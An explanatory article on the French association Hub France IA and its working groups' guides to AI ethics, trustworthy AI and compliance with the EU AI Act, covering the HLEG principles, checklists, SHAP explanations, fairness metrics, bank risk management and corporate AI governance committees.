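# Hub France IA's working groups on AI ethics and trustworthy AI

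## The association, its members and the European principles, 2017 to 2021

Hub France IA is a French non-profit association, founded in 2017, that promotes the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) in companies and public bodies. Much of what it publishes comes from its working groups, in which volunteers, mostly from member organisations, share experience and write a document. Several groups have written free guides to AI ethics and to "trustworthy AI" (*IA de confiance* in French), which a panel of advisers to the European Commission defined in 2019 as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The guides try to turn the panel's principles into tasks for a project team or a manager.

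The Hub is an *association loi 1901*, the usual French legal form for clubs, charities and trade bodies. Members of such an association may not share out its profits. *Founder of Hub France IA and CEO ALEIA*, a page from the Rise of AI conference, presents the entrepreneur Antoine Couret as the Hub's founder. *NPCDE members*, a page of the French national ethics committee (CCNE), describes Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, as a founding member. According to *Hub France IA*, a profile in the trade publication ActuIA, Rim Tehraoui succeeded Couret as president in 2024. A board renewed every three years sets the strategy, which all members can debate at a yearly general assembly.

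The mission statement has changed little. Hub France IA's December 2023 presentation, *Fédérer les acteurs français de l'IA*, gives the aim as speeding up the development and adoption of "responsible, ethical and sovereign" AI across the economy, where "sovereign" means roughly that France and Europe do not depend on foreign suppliers. The association's older entry in the EU Transparency Register, dated April 2018 and republished in LobbyFacts' *Hub France IA*, gives the aim as spreading the understanding and good use of AI, and includes social, legal and ethical questions in the work. Ethics was therefore part of the Hub's work early on, but within a programme to get more organisations to use AI rather than to act as a watchdog.

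In its register entry, the Hub declared that all its funding in 2020 was private money from members. This may have changed, since CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists the Hub as a partner in AI Factory France, a project under an EU research programme. Some publications also have a sponsor. In *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, Cronel, Epalle and colleagues (2026) thank the company Sigma Nova for making their white paper possible. None of these sources gives an amount.

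### How many members

Published figures for Hub France IA's membership differ. In May 2023, its *Présentation du projet de livre blanc* gave more than 120 member companies and institutions, including over 100 AI start-ups; the rest were large groups, smaller firms, public institutions and schools. By December 2023 the Hub had over 130 members and some 50 partners. Its English website, which mentions an event of December 2024, lists more than 200 member organisations and, in the same line, more than 800 members; further down the page, the 800 are "members and partners". A 2025 brochure, *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, gives more than 300 members on one page and more than 300 "members, organizations and volunteer experts" on another. ActuIA's profile gives over 150 members and partners together, fewer than the combined total of the Hub's own member and partner figures for December 2023.

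The lower numbers count organisations, while the higher ones seem to include individual people as well. As slight evidence of this, the white paper by Cronel and colleagues lists one contributor, Ysens de France, as a member of Hub France IA, with no employer. The counts of organisations are the safer guide to the association's size. There were about 120 in early 2023 and about 200 a year or two later, mostly start-ups in both cases. Only about 80 people attended the general assembly of June 2025, according to Hub France IA's newsletter *IA frugale l'illusion d'un progrès sans projet* (2025).

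### How a working group runs

Only members may join a group, and members or "recognized experts" lead it. The April 2023 newsletter opens with Tordjman's *Comment mettre en place une IA éthique* (2023), a column by the head of a training company, and includes a calendar of meetings. The ethics group met once that month, and the banking and health groups met twice. A possible new group on construction held an "exploratory" meeting, which gives some idea of how a group starts.

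The banking and auditability group gave the clearest account of its method, in Hub France IA's slides *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d'IA* (2023). Risk specialists from three banks (BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale) met twice a month. Each bank first listed the risks of AI systems and the controls that reduce them. The group then merged the lists into 35 risks, chose the ten most important, attached controls to each and published a white paper in October 2022.

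BNP Paribas (2022) is one of the few accounts by a participant. It confirms which three banks took part and the broad procedure, and adds that the bank's participants came from all three "lines of defence", meaning the staff who take risks, those who check them and the internal auditors. Léa Deleris, who works on risk at the bank, said she was surprised, and reassured, at how far the banks already agreed. Besides the modelling itself, the banks saw the main dangers in data management and in people not understanding what AI is good and bad at. The account is friendly and comes from a co-signatory, so it is good evidence of how the group worked but weaker evidence that the result was useful.

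Six groups matter for AI ethics and trustworthy AI:

- **Ethics**: active since 2017; academics and companies compare their experience with ethics charters and tools, and wrote a practical guide.
- **Trustworthy AI**: wrote a 2025 report on governance, aimed mainly at large organisations.
- **Banking and auditability**: AI and risk experts from the three banks, on controlling AI risks in a regulated sector.
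- **AI Act compass** (*Boussole de l'AI Act*): lawyers and technical experts who help firms work out which rules of the EU's AI law apply to them.
- **Generative AI**: studies systems that produce text or images, and published a guide to choosing a model in June 2024.
- **AI security**: analyses attacks on AI systems and defences against them; the 2023 lists have it as "cybersecurity".

No list contains all six groups. The English website leaves out banking and trustworthy AI, and the 2025 brochure leaves out ethics as well, although the trustworthy AI report from the same year describes the ethics group as one of the association's own. The lists are probably selective. No list from 2023 to 2025 includes a group on explainability, the ability to account for an AI system and its decisions, but the ethics guide has a chapter on it. It is unclear whether a separate group existed before 2023.

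### Who took part

The second edition of Hub France IA's ethics guide, *L'IA éthique en pratique* (2024), lists 21 people. The three coordinators came from the firm AIthics, the public employment service France Travail (jointly with the École normale supérieure) and the association's staff. The 16 contributors included people from La Poste, the Gendarmerie, the national computer-science institute INRIA, the law firm Fidal, the computer-vision company XXII and Zaion, which makes voice assistants for customer service. Rodolphe Gelin of Ampere, Renault's electric-car business, was on a two-person expert committee.

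Hub France IA's 2025 report on trustworthy AI, *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*, had a narrower range of contributors. The association wrote it with the consultancy Wavestone, which employed seven of the 18 people listed as leaders or contributors. The others came from the railway company SNCF, La Poste, the nuclear safety authority ASNR and several small firms, including Giskard and Numalis, which sell tools for testing AI models. Consultants, lawyers and toolmakers know the subject well, but they also earn money when companies seek help with it, which is relevant when reading the guides.

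A contributor's employer is not necessarily a member. Some employers' membership is documented. XXII and Numalis appear under members' news in the April 2023 newsletter, and a later one, Hub France IA's *IA et musique entre innovation et éthique quel avenir* (2024), describes IL Expansions, the employer of another contributor to the ethics guide, as a member. La Poste has a closer tie through Bertrand Cassar, its head of data governance, who is a vice-president of the association, contributed to the ethics guide and signed off the trustworthy AI report. The contributor list alone does not show whether the Gendarmerie or INRIA is a member. The rule that only members may join the working groups suggests that they are, but the 2026 white paper also lists members of parliament as contributors because they were interviewed for it.

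A name on the list does not commit the employer to the text either. Cronel and colleagues include a notice that only Hub France IA is responsible for the content of their paper. BNP Paribas, however, announced that it had co-signed the banking paper.

### The European guidelines

Most of this work goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) presented in April 2019. The Commission had set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Hub declared in the EU register that some of its own members sat on the HLEG, but did not name them.

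The guidelines move from the general to the particular. At the top stand three components: trustworthy AI obeys the law, respects ethical values, and is robust, both technically and in its social setting. The experts left the law to lawmakers and worked out the other two. From the fundamental rights in the EU treaties they drew four ethical principles:

- **Respect for human autonomy**: people keep the power to decide for themselves, and AI does not deceive or manipulate them.
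- **Prevention of harm**: systems are safe, with special care for vulnerable people.
- **Fairness**: benefits and costs fall justly, without unfair bias, and people can contest a decision.
- **Explicability**: the purpose of a system is open, and those it affects can get an explanation as far as possible.

The experts acknowledged that the principles can conflict. They gave the example of predictive policing, which may prevent harm but also intrude on liberty and privacy.

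Below the principles come seven requirements, meant for every AI system throughout its life. In its ethics guide Hub France IA pairs each of them with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's later law on AI:

| HLEG requirement | What it asks for | Main AI Act articles in the Hub's pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise the system and step in | 13, 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, security, a fallback plan | 15 |
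| Privacy and data governance | Good data and legitimate access to it | 10 |
| Transparency | Explanations suited to the audience; people know they are dealing with AI | 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Varied data and users; the people affected have a say | 10 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Attention to effects on society and nature | 95 |
| Accountability | Systems that auditors can examine; a way to seek redress | 19 |

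The guidelines closed with a draft list of questions, which organisations tried out in 2019. The final version, published in July 2020, is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It breaks each of the seven requirements into questions for the team that builds or uses a system. On oversight, for instance, the team states whether a person intervenes in each decision or only supervises, and whether there is a procedure for stopping the system safely. ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment, and nobody checks the answers.

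### From principles to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess a person's credit or screen job applicants. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining systems carry few duties. The provider, who puts a system on the market, has the heaviest obligations, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, has lighter ones.

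This law incorporates the seven requirements unevenly. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, recalls them as non-binding principles. Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 turn several of them into binding rules, but only for high-risk systems. Article 95, which the Hub matches to social and environmental well-being, only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Article 19 covers keeping a system's automatic logs, a small part of what the HLEG meant by accountability. For an ordinary low-risk system, most of the 2019 requirements therefore remain voluntary, and a company that wants to follow them has to work out how on its own.

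The requirement of "non-discrimination and fairness" is hard to apply because it does not specify which standard of fairness to use. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 80 people in the first group would repay but only 50 in the second. If the bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and nobody else, good payers have the same chance in both groups. This meets a standard called equal opportunity, which the banking group's slides list as one possible test for bias. But the bank approves 72 people from the first group and 45 from the second, so the model fails the standard of equal approval rates. In its ethics guide, Hub France IA acknowledges that questions such as which criterion to judge fairness by, or how much automation is desirable, have no immediate answer, and that an organisation must deliberate on them with those concerned.

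Explainability raised a similar difficulty. Deleris of BNP Paribas observed in 2022 that there had been a lot of academic research on explaining AI, but few studies of how to fit the methods into daily operations. Hub France IA reports that when the members of the trustworthy AI group first met, they found "no clear consensus" on what trustworthy AI covers, even though the HLEG had defined it years earlier.

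In July 2021 the three banks' group replied to the European Commission's draft AI regulation with Hub France IA's *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne pour la réglementation* (2021). The bankers agreed that AI needed regulation and that risk was the right basis for it, but they found many of the requirements unworkable and asked for principles that firms could fit into their existing procedures. They gave retraining as an example. A model becomes less accurate as the world changes and its training data goes out of date, so banks retrain their models regularly. The draft required a new assessment after any "substantial modification", and the bankers could not tell whether retraining counted as one. They warned that if it did, firms would retrain less often and the systems would get worse.

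## The ethics guide and its checklists, 2021 to 2024

The ethics group began writing a guide in 2021, four years after it was formed. The AI Act was still a draft, and the members wanted to help organisations prepare for it by sharing what had worked for them. Hub France IA published the first version in 2023. The second, dated December 2024, is 68 pages long and takes account of the EU's adoption of the Act and the spread of generative AI since the first version. The association put the text in the public domain, so anyone may copy or adapt it without permission.

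### Seven principles from two sources

The group writes that it "redefined" its principles, starting from the HLEG's guidelines and the work of Numeum, the French digital industry's trade body. Numeum's *Guide pratique pour des IA éthiques* (2021) grew out of seven workshops with more than 350 participants in late 2020. Gaëlle Pinson, then the Hub's managing director, appears among the partners. Numeum settled on six qualities: an ethical system respects personal data, is fair, is transparent, is honest with its users, stays under human control and is secure.

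On the next page of its own guide, the ethics group describes its seven principles as those of the HLEG. The two lists are close but not identical:

| Principle in the guide | Sub-principles | Closest HLEG requirement | Articles of the adopted AI Act cited in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Robustness; reliable results; physical protection | Technical robustness and safety | 5, 15 |
| Sustainable impact | Environment; economy and society; health | Societal and environmental well-being | 95 |
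| Autonomy | Three levels of human control; consent | Human agency and oversight | None (13 and 14 in the introduction) |
| Human responsibility | Bearing the consequences; audits | Accountability | 10, 25 (19 in the introduction) |
| Explainability | Transparency; justifiability; intelligibility | Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 50 |
| Fairness | Bias; diversity of designers; open access | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4, 10 |
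| Privacy | Anonymity; control and consent | Privacy and data governance | None (10 in the introduction) |

The HLEG had grouped data governance with privacy, whereas the ethics group covers the quality of training data mostly under fairness and explainability. The group also moved a way to contest decisions from accountability to autonomy, and the involvement of the people affected from fairness to sustainable impact. It added open access, meaning that a company shares code or non-confidential data where it can.

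Numeum's influence is clearest in the sub-principles. Numeum's guide also covers reliable results, diverse design teams and robustness, and the Hub's explanation of why machine-learning systems cannot guarantee reproducible results follows Numeum's almost word for word. But Numeum left out whether a system is good for society, because it wanted advice that would apply to any system, whatever its purpose. The Hub brought that question back, and the first item on its environmental checklist is whether a less damaging method, possibly without AI, would meet the same need.

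Signatories of Numeum's *Manifeste pour des IA éthiques* (2021) publicly commit to applying its method and, where relevant, its recommendations, while the Hub's guide includes no such pledge.

### How well the legal references hold up

Some of the group's pairings of HLEG requirements with the AI Act are weak. For example, it pairs accountability with log-keeping. Article 19 of the Act normally requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs help an auditor reconstruct what a system did, but they don't give anyone a right to redress. Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, is a better match, and the group cites it in the chapter on responsibility.

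The voluntary codes that the group matches to social and environmental well-being create no duty for companies either. Article 95 of the EU AI Act obliges only the Commission's AI Office and the member states, which must encourage such codes.

The group also offers its "model notice", a short description of how a team built a model, as a way to meet Article 12(2) of the EU AI Act. But *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) concerns events that a system logs automatically while it runs. A written notice has more to do with Article 11, which covers technical documentation.

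The revision was also incomplete. The privacy chapter still cites Article 52 of the 2021 draft for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, although the explainability chapter correctly cites Article 50 of the final text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act. The guide is a reasonable introduction to the subjects the law covers, but a team that wants to know its duties needs the current law.

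### From principle to checklist

In each of the seven chapters, the group defines a principle and divides it into two to four sub-principles, 20 in all. Each sub-principle has a definition and a table of good practices. Two empty columns beside the practices are headed "does this concern my project?" and "if so, have I taken this point into account?"

The group defines robustness as stable performance when something goes wrong. Its example is a system that tells dog breeds apart. If most of the training pictures of wolfdogs have snow in the background, the system may learn to recognise snow. The group lists eight practices, including that the team should choose measures of robustness before it designs the system, describe the conditions in which the system will work, and make sure that it hands over to a person when the data is corrupted. Describing those conditions for the dog classifier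 would probably show that it needs to be tested on pictures without snow.

The practices vary in quality. Anyone can check whether a team has set up a procedure for reporting faults, but "Maintain the stability of the system" only restates the aim. Another item recommends estimating, where possible, the percentage of foreseeable uses that are beneficial or harmful and setting a threshold, but the group gives no method for counting uses.

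The most practical addition for generative AI is advice for companies that build on another firm's model. These companies often cannot find out what data went into the model. The group advises them to ask the supplier and to note the date of the request and any reply. This leaves a record of what the company knew when it chose the model, though the model remains just as opaque.

Numeum has a quicker way to find the relevant advice than the Hub's guide, whose users have to judge relevance one item at a time. A team using Numeum's method answers yes or no to some 20 questions about its project, such as whether the system helps to make decisions about people or keeps learning in use. A matrix then links the answers to the ethical topics that need the most attention.

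### Human control and responsibility

Before development starts, the group wants the team to decide how much to delegate to the system. It distinguishes three levels of control, which a bank's lending system can illustrate:

- **Human in command**: people decide throughout, and also choose when to use the system at all. Bank staff make every lending decision and may consult the model or ignore it.
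- **Human in the loop**: the system needs human action at chosen stages. The model sorts the applications, but a loan officer has to approve each refusal.
- **Human on the loop**: the system runs without human intervention, and people supervise it. The model grants and refuses loans while staff read summary reports and can stop it in an emergency.

The choice depends on the task, the operator's role and the risk to fundamental rights. The group accepts supervision alone where the risk is low or the system works too fast for anyone to step in. But it insists that "on the loop" does not mean "out of the loop", and asks for a way to intervene in an emergency. For very fast systems, this can only mean stopping the whole process, since nobody could correct individual decisions in time.

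The lending example would run into a legal limit at the third level. According to the group, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids any automatic decision that has legal effects on a person. This slightly overstates the rule, because the GDPR allows exceptions, for instance with the person's explicit consent. The group also wants people to be able to contest what a system does and to opt out of it.

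The group holds that only humans can be responsible for the use of a system's results, and that certification does not release them from this responsibility. Before any system goes into use, an organisation should therefore work out who is responsible for what along the supply chain, including the maker of any pre-trained model. It should also set up a procedure for reporting, recording and handling adverse events, accessible to everyone from developers to end users. This procedure is modelled on health care, where staff report incidents so that others can learn from them.

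Each system then gets a "model owner", a single technical representative for everyone working on the model. The team lists the adverse events it can foresee and settles, by contract if necessary, what would make each party liable. The group admits the list covers only foreseeable harm. For unforeseeable harm, the organisation depends on its reporting procedure and on being able to repair the damage afterwards.

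### Explaining a system and its results

Explainability takes up more of the guide than almost any other principle. Hub France IA divides it into three steps. Transparency covers how the system works technically. Justifiability connects those workings to arguments that a person can follow and dispute. Intelligibility means presenting all this in a form that suits a particular user. The group compares a model to a car. Transparency gives access to the engine's design, while justifiability requires understanding how that design makes the car move.

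Transparency begins with the choice of model. The designer should prefer the statistically simplest algorithm, if possible a rule-based one. If that does not perform well enough, the designer should weigh performance against complexity and explain why a more complex model is necessary. The group warns against using machine learning just for the technical challenge or the "AI" label.

The model notice records the result of these choices. In it, the team describes how it prepared the data, which model it chose and how, which settings it fixed itself, and under what conditions the results are valid. The team also lists major changes. The notice is for outsiders with some technical training and should summarise what sets this model apart, since a full catalogue of models would not help them understand this one.

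Users also need to know that AI is involved, and the group reminds designers that generated text, images and sound must be identifiable as AI-generated. The European Commission said the Act's rules on labelling such content would apply from 2 August 2026.

#### What a SHAP score means

When a model is too complex for anyone to follow from input to result, the group allows tools that reconstruct the main influences afterwards. One is SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), which divides a single prediction among the variables behind it. The idea comes from game theory, where the same calculation divides a team's winnings according to what each player contributes on average.

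Suppose a model estimates the risk that a borrower will not repay. The average applicant scores 0.30, Mr U scores 0.64, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.35. To keep the example simple, the model uses only salary and existing debt. SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.34 between them, and the order in which it adds them matters:

| Order | Score after the first variable | Salary adds | Debt adds |
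|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, then debt | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Debt, then salary | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The guide warns about scores like this one. A SHAP score of 0.21 for a man's salary does not show that his salary caused the refusal. In the invented case above, salary has the higher score, yet without it the estimate would still be 0.40 and the bank would still refuse the loan. SHAP also describes only how the model uses its data. Salary may be standing in for something else, such as job security, so the score does not show why people fail to repay.

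#### Whether the explanation is reliable

The problem is harder with generative AI, where a company may have access to a model only through its supplier's interface. The group asks for evidence that the explanation technique is reliable, but does not specify what would count as evidence. One checklist item ends with "confidence interval?" Numeum suggests trying several techniques and keeping the conclusions they share. This is sensible, but techniques with the same flaw can agree on a wrong conclusion.

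Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning, which needs similar caution. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and the reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer. The ethics group mentions these "chains of thought" only briefly, as something to test regularly.

For justifiability, the team compares the system's operations with how a person would reason in the same case, and documents where the two differ. For example, a face-recognition system with separate modules for ears, nose and mouth somewhat resembles a person checking a face part by part. The group concedes that if a system does not follow rules, people can still interpret the links it finds, but the interpretation has no logical foundation.

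Intelligibility depends on the audience. In one of the guide's examples, an insurance recommendation system changes from rules to a neural network. A specialist needs to be told only that. The version for sales staff adds that the price used to follow from the customer's risk profile and level of cover, and that the system now estimates it from the success of past recommendations. The group advises testing whether users find such material explanatory. Such tests are useful, but people can also find a wrong explanation clear. In a more doubtful example, a data scientist suggests SHAP to a sales engineer who has to "convince" potential customers. The group says elsewhere that users must know the tool's limits, but someone who wants to make a sale has little reason to dwell on them.

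### Choosing a standard of fairness

In the fairness chapter, the working group first observes that people define unfairness in very different ways. One approach is to treat similar individuals similarly. Another is to compare groups, for example by their approval rates or by how often the system makes a certain kind of mistake. The working group adds that the standards for groups are often incompatible with each other, and that a system may treat women and people from a region acceptably on average but still disadvantage women from that region.

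Better predictions do not remove the conflict between equal opportunity and equal approval rates, as a second loan example with invented figures shows. In each of two groups, 100 people apply for a loan; 60 would repay in the first group and 40 in the second. A perfect predictor accepts every good payer and nobody else, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%. To approve 50% of each group, the bank has to refuse 10 good payers in the first and accept 10 people in the second who will not repay. Any other common rate between 40% and 60% also leads to 20 mistakes, and only the split between refused good payers and bad loans changes.

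There are arguments for both standards. If the second group repays less often because of past discrimination, using a perfect predictor prolongs the disadvantage, and equal approval may help to end it. But a loan that someone cannot repay also harms the borrower, and the 10 good payers who lose out have done nothing wrong.

In its checklist, the group leaves it to the company to identify the bias it wants to correct, pick a metric that matches it, and choose and justify a method of correction. The company can change the training data, the training itself or the finished model's decisions. Correcting the decisions afterwards is the easiest, but according to the group it often works less well. The group lists regulation and "company culture" as grounds for choosing a metric. Company culture is a weak basis if the people affected by mistakes have no say, although elsewhere in the guide the group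 calls for deliberation with people inside and outside the organisation.

For language models, the group points to CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for measuring social stereotypes. The original is in English, but there is a French adaptation, which matters because results in one language may not hold in another.

### The box-ticking objection

A team can quickly answer "yes" to every question on a checklist without changing anything, and its company may benefit from doing so. The group suggests that companies can use their work on ethics in their social-responsibility reporting. Bertrand Cassar, one of the guide's contributors, also notes in *AI ethics in practice* (2025) that an ethical framework can improve an organisation's reputation.

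The group anticipated the objection and answers it with the maturity grid, which collects the recommendations and arranges them by stage of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. An organisation uses the grid to pick out the recommendations that matter for its project, compare them with what it already does, and plan for the rest. The group insists that the grid is meant to help an organisation ask what it is doing, why, what it could do differently, and where the dilemmas are, and that it is not a checklist.

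Some dilemmas have no solution that satisfies every principle. Very precise results may require more personal data, more energy or a model that is harder to explain. A company that trains its own model for transparency uses energy it could have saved by reusing an existing one. The group wants organisations to identify such conflicts and give reasons for their choices. In *Éthique et intelligence artificielle* (2023), Anthéa Serafin, another contributor, similarly describes ethics as voluntary, case-by-case questioning, in which people weigh their values against the benefits and risks of an action.

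This is a good answer for the grid, but it does not fully cover the checklists in the seven chapters. In the introduction, the group recommends the checklists as a way for practitioners to "quickly" confirm that they have considered a principle. The checklists' two columns have no space for reasons, evidence or the name of whoever decided, so a team that wants to argue its choices openly, as the group recommends, has to record its arguments elsewhere.

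## Company governance and compliance with the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, Hub France IA's other groups worked largely on the records that the ethics checklists leave out: who made each decision, why, and where an auditor can find the file. They also extended the advice from single projects to whole organisations, which must know what AI they use before they can control it.

### The banks' method

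The first of these documents was Hub France IA's *Opérationnaliser la gestion des risques des systèmes d'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), a 68-page white paper by the banking and auditability group. It builds on the Hub's *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d'Intelligence Artificielle* (2022), in which the same three banks analysed the risks. In the 2024 paper, the bankers asked how to equip risk management so that complying with the AI Act costs less. In December 2022, before the law's final requirements were known, more than half of the companies surveyed by the Hub and its European partners had put the cost of compliance between €160,000 and €330,000.

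Banks were better prepared for the AI Act because their regulators already required them to control their models. They have rules on data quality, and a team separate from the developers often reviews a model before the bank uses it. In a speech, Denis Beau (2025) of the Banque de France agreed that finance was well equipped for the Act, since it was familiar with the Act's requirements for data governance, traceability and robustness. But he noted that the Act mainly protects fundamental rights, while financial rules protect stability and a firm's ability to meet its commitments to customers. A bank that is very good at catching models that lose money can therefore still overlook one that treats applicants unfairly.

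The bankers follow a system from the first idea to its daily use, and attach to each step some documents or tools that can later serve as evidence:

| Step | Main task | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Project definition | Collect ideas and choose among them | List of ideas, log of decisions |
| Feasibility | Make a first estimate of the risk | Triage score or risk matrix |
| Business objectives | Define the need, estimate the value, decide whether to launch | Scoping note, table of responsibilities, list of metrics |
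| Data governance | Check the data's origin, quality and permitted uses | Data dictionary, access forms, quality checks |
| Modelling | Build, compare and select models | Model documentation, performance table, independent review |
| IT | Put the model into service and monitor it | Deployment plan, model inventory, monitoring guide |
| Handover | Prepare the staff who will use it | User guide, training kit, feedback form |

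Security and the protection of personal data run alongside all seven steps.

If a system keeps learning while in use, a bank may be unable to keep the exact version that made a particular prediction. The group suggests storing an explanation of each prediction instead, such as its SHAP scores. It also wants banks to compare a new model with the existing process, simple rules and human performance, as well as with other AI models, which may show that the task doesn't need AI.

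#### The triage score

The triage score determines how closely to watch a project. The group took the idea from SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk in banks. The group suggests rating a project from 0 to 1 on its impact, its complexity and how well the bank could monitor its performance, then combining the three ratings, but it does not specify how.

This matters more than it may seem. In the invented example below, a higher number means more risk, and the bank takes a simple average:

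| Project | Impact | Complexity | Difficulty of monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summaries of internal meetings | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The meeting tool is rated as riskier, although a mistake in credit scoring can lead to someone being refused a home loan. To avoid underrating projects like credit scoring, a bank could fully assess every high-impact project, whatever its average score. It would also need a separate legal check, because the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, however simple the model is.

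#### What the bankers left open

The bankers wrote before the final text of the Act came out. They included no legal analysis of their tools and warned that the tools did not fully match the Act's requirements. A small sign of the early drafting is that one table places the EU's product-safety laws in Annex II of the Act, while a later page correctly places them in Annex I.

They also examined commercial software for managing the process and found that it only partly covered the steps. They chose products that a member organisation already used or a member company sold, so the finding may not hold for the rest of the market.

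### The compass group's sheets

The AI Act compass group set out to connect the bankers' steps to the law. It publishes sheets that are often only a few pages long. Hub France IA's *AI Act* (July 2024) gives the law's key dates and recommends that companies list their systems, determine the risk level of each and their own role, and then draw up the duties that follow.

In September, Hub France IA (2024) published a sheet of key definitions that quotes the Act and adds the Hub's own interpretation. One entry addresses whether retraining a model counts as a "substantial modification", a question that had worried the three banks in 2021. The Hub's interpretation is that retraining does not count if the provider planned for such changes in the design and documented them.

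Clusif (2026), a French information security association, includes retraining among the changes that can turn a deployer into a provider, with the heavier duties of that role. This is compatible with the previous reading. A supplier that documents monthly retraining in advance stays within its original assessment, while a customer that retrains the supplier's model in a way the supplier did not plan for may become a provider. Companies that buy AI should settle with the supplier which case applies before anyone adjusts the model.

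A single system can also fall under several sets of rules. Hub France IA's *AI Act : différents scénarii de classification* (2025) covers three categories: high-risk systems, systems that contain a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks), and systems with special transparency duties. A system can belong to any combination of these, including none, which gives eight possible cases. A chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants using a general-purpose model would belong to all three categories.

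#### Defining a project

The sheet of March 2025, Hub France IA's *Définition d'un projet* (2025), shows how the group works. It covers the bankers' first two steps in three stages:

1. **Ideas.** People from one area of the business meet AI experts and name problems or opportunities that AI might address. They list the ideas and open a project file for each.
2. **Priorities.** The company compares the ideas with its strategy, explains why the project needs AI at all, and confirms that the Act does not ban the practice. It then decides whether to continue.
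3. **Feasibility.** The team makes a first estimate of the risk under the Act and the company's own policy, works out whether the company would be provider or deployer, and opens a register of risks.

The team updates the project file throughout the system's life. The file holds the aims, the reason for using AI, the expected value, the available data, the risk level, the company's role and each decision to continue or stop. A separate log records the date, place and participants of each decision, so that people can later trace why the company went ahead and who was involved.

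The Hub says that the Act does not require the project file and that the file cannot replace the legal documentation. The sheet links most of the file's items to articles of the Act, but some of the links are loose. For example, it cites Article 72 for a company's role, but that article covers monitoring a system after it goes on the market, while Article 3 defines the roles.

#### From business needs to daily use

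In the next sheet, Hub France IA's *Objectifs métier* (2025), the group distinguishes a system's *destination* from its *finalité*, which companies easily confuse. The provider defines the *destination*, the uses for which the system is intended, and the deployer chooses a *finalité*, a particular purpose within those limits. For instance, a provider may sell a transcription tool for professional meetings, and a company may use it for the minutes of its internal meetings. If someone changes the *destination*, the group treats the result as a new product that needs its own compliance work.

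Among Hub France IA's later sheets, *Modélisation* (2025) lists the documents that a team building a high-risk system should prepare, including the instructions for deployers. *Transfert au métier* covers the handover to users. If a system scores well on technical measures but does not meet the business need, the group advises the team to question the measures and go back to modelling. This is useful because a team can otherwise spend months improving a score that has little to do with the users' problem.

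### Governing the whole organisation

*Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*, the trustworthy AI group's 2025 report with Wavestone, mainly addresses the problem that a company can manage each project well and still have dozens of AI systems that nobody has checked. Hub France IA aimed the report at large organisations, which often experiment with AI first and have the most complicated chains of responsibility.

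The first task is to choose principles. The group starts from the HLEG guidelines but expects each organisation to adapt them to its culture and its use of AI. A company that only buys AI has different concerns from one that builds it. The group could have stated the limits of this freedom more firmly, because a company's legal duties apply however it adapts the principles.

#### The committee

The group then recommends a trustworthy AI committee, made up of people from across the organisation and outside experts such as lawyers, academics and philosophers. It has three functions:

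- **Strategy**: it guides decisions on how the organisation uses and develops AI.
- **Control**: it checks that management's guidelines respect those decisions.
- **Arbitration**: it helps to settle difficult cases, especially ethical ones.

The committee also writes policies, follows changes in the law, keeps the register of AI systems and runs a help desk. Under the proposed schedule, project teams would meet the local AI contacts twice a month, and these contacts would meet the committee monthly. The committee would meet the legal, risk, security and data protection staff every two months. A council that includes top management would meet when a serious risk or incident requires it.

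The group wants human resources, business departments and social-responsibility staff involved at every stage, because technical and compliance teams tend to neglect the effects on work. It also mentions organisations that consult employees chosen by lot; the insurer MAIF has published proposals from one such consultation. A weakness of the plan is that the same committee writes the rules, helps projects follow them and checks the result. The group recommends separating developers from evaluators, and an organisation would be wise to apply the same idea to the committee, for example by having internal auditors review its work.

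#### Central or local control

The group compares three ways to spread this work, including a decentralised and a centralised model. In the decentralised model, existing business, IT and legal teams take on AI duties. The organisation needs little restructuring, but people learn more slowly and teams may apply different standards. In the centralised model, a dedicated team builds expertise quickly and treats projects consistently. The team may also lose touch with daily work, and projects compete for its time.

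The group leans towards a hybrid model, with central strategy and local application. In one of its two examples, executives and outside experts set the direction, four leads (technical, legal, ethical and business) steer jointly, and trained contacts in each branch follow the projects. The examples are anonymous and include no results, so they illustrate the hybrid model but do not show that it works better than the other models.

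The group calls its report preliminary and leaves small and medium-sized organisations for possible later work. Four levels of meetings would be too many for a firm of 40 people. Since Wavestone also sells advice on setting up such structures, a company has reason to ask which of the committees it needs.

### Finding and sorting the systems

The process centres on the AI register, which covers systems in use, in development and at the idea stage, whether built or bought. Each entry gives the data sources, technology, business purpose, people affected and a first view of the legal risk. The bankers had placed their model inventory at the IT step, when a model goes into service. The trustworthy AI group wants the inventory to come before any risk assessment, which makes sense for an organisation that already uses AI systems it has never listed.

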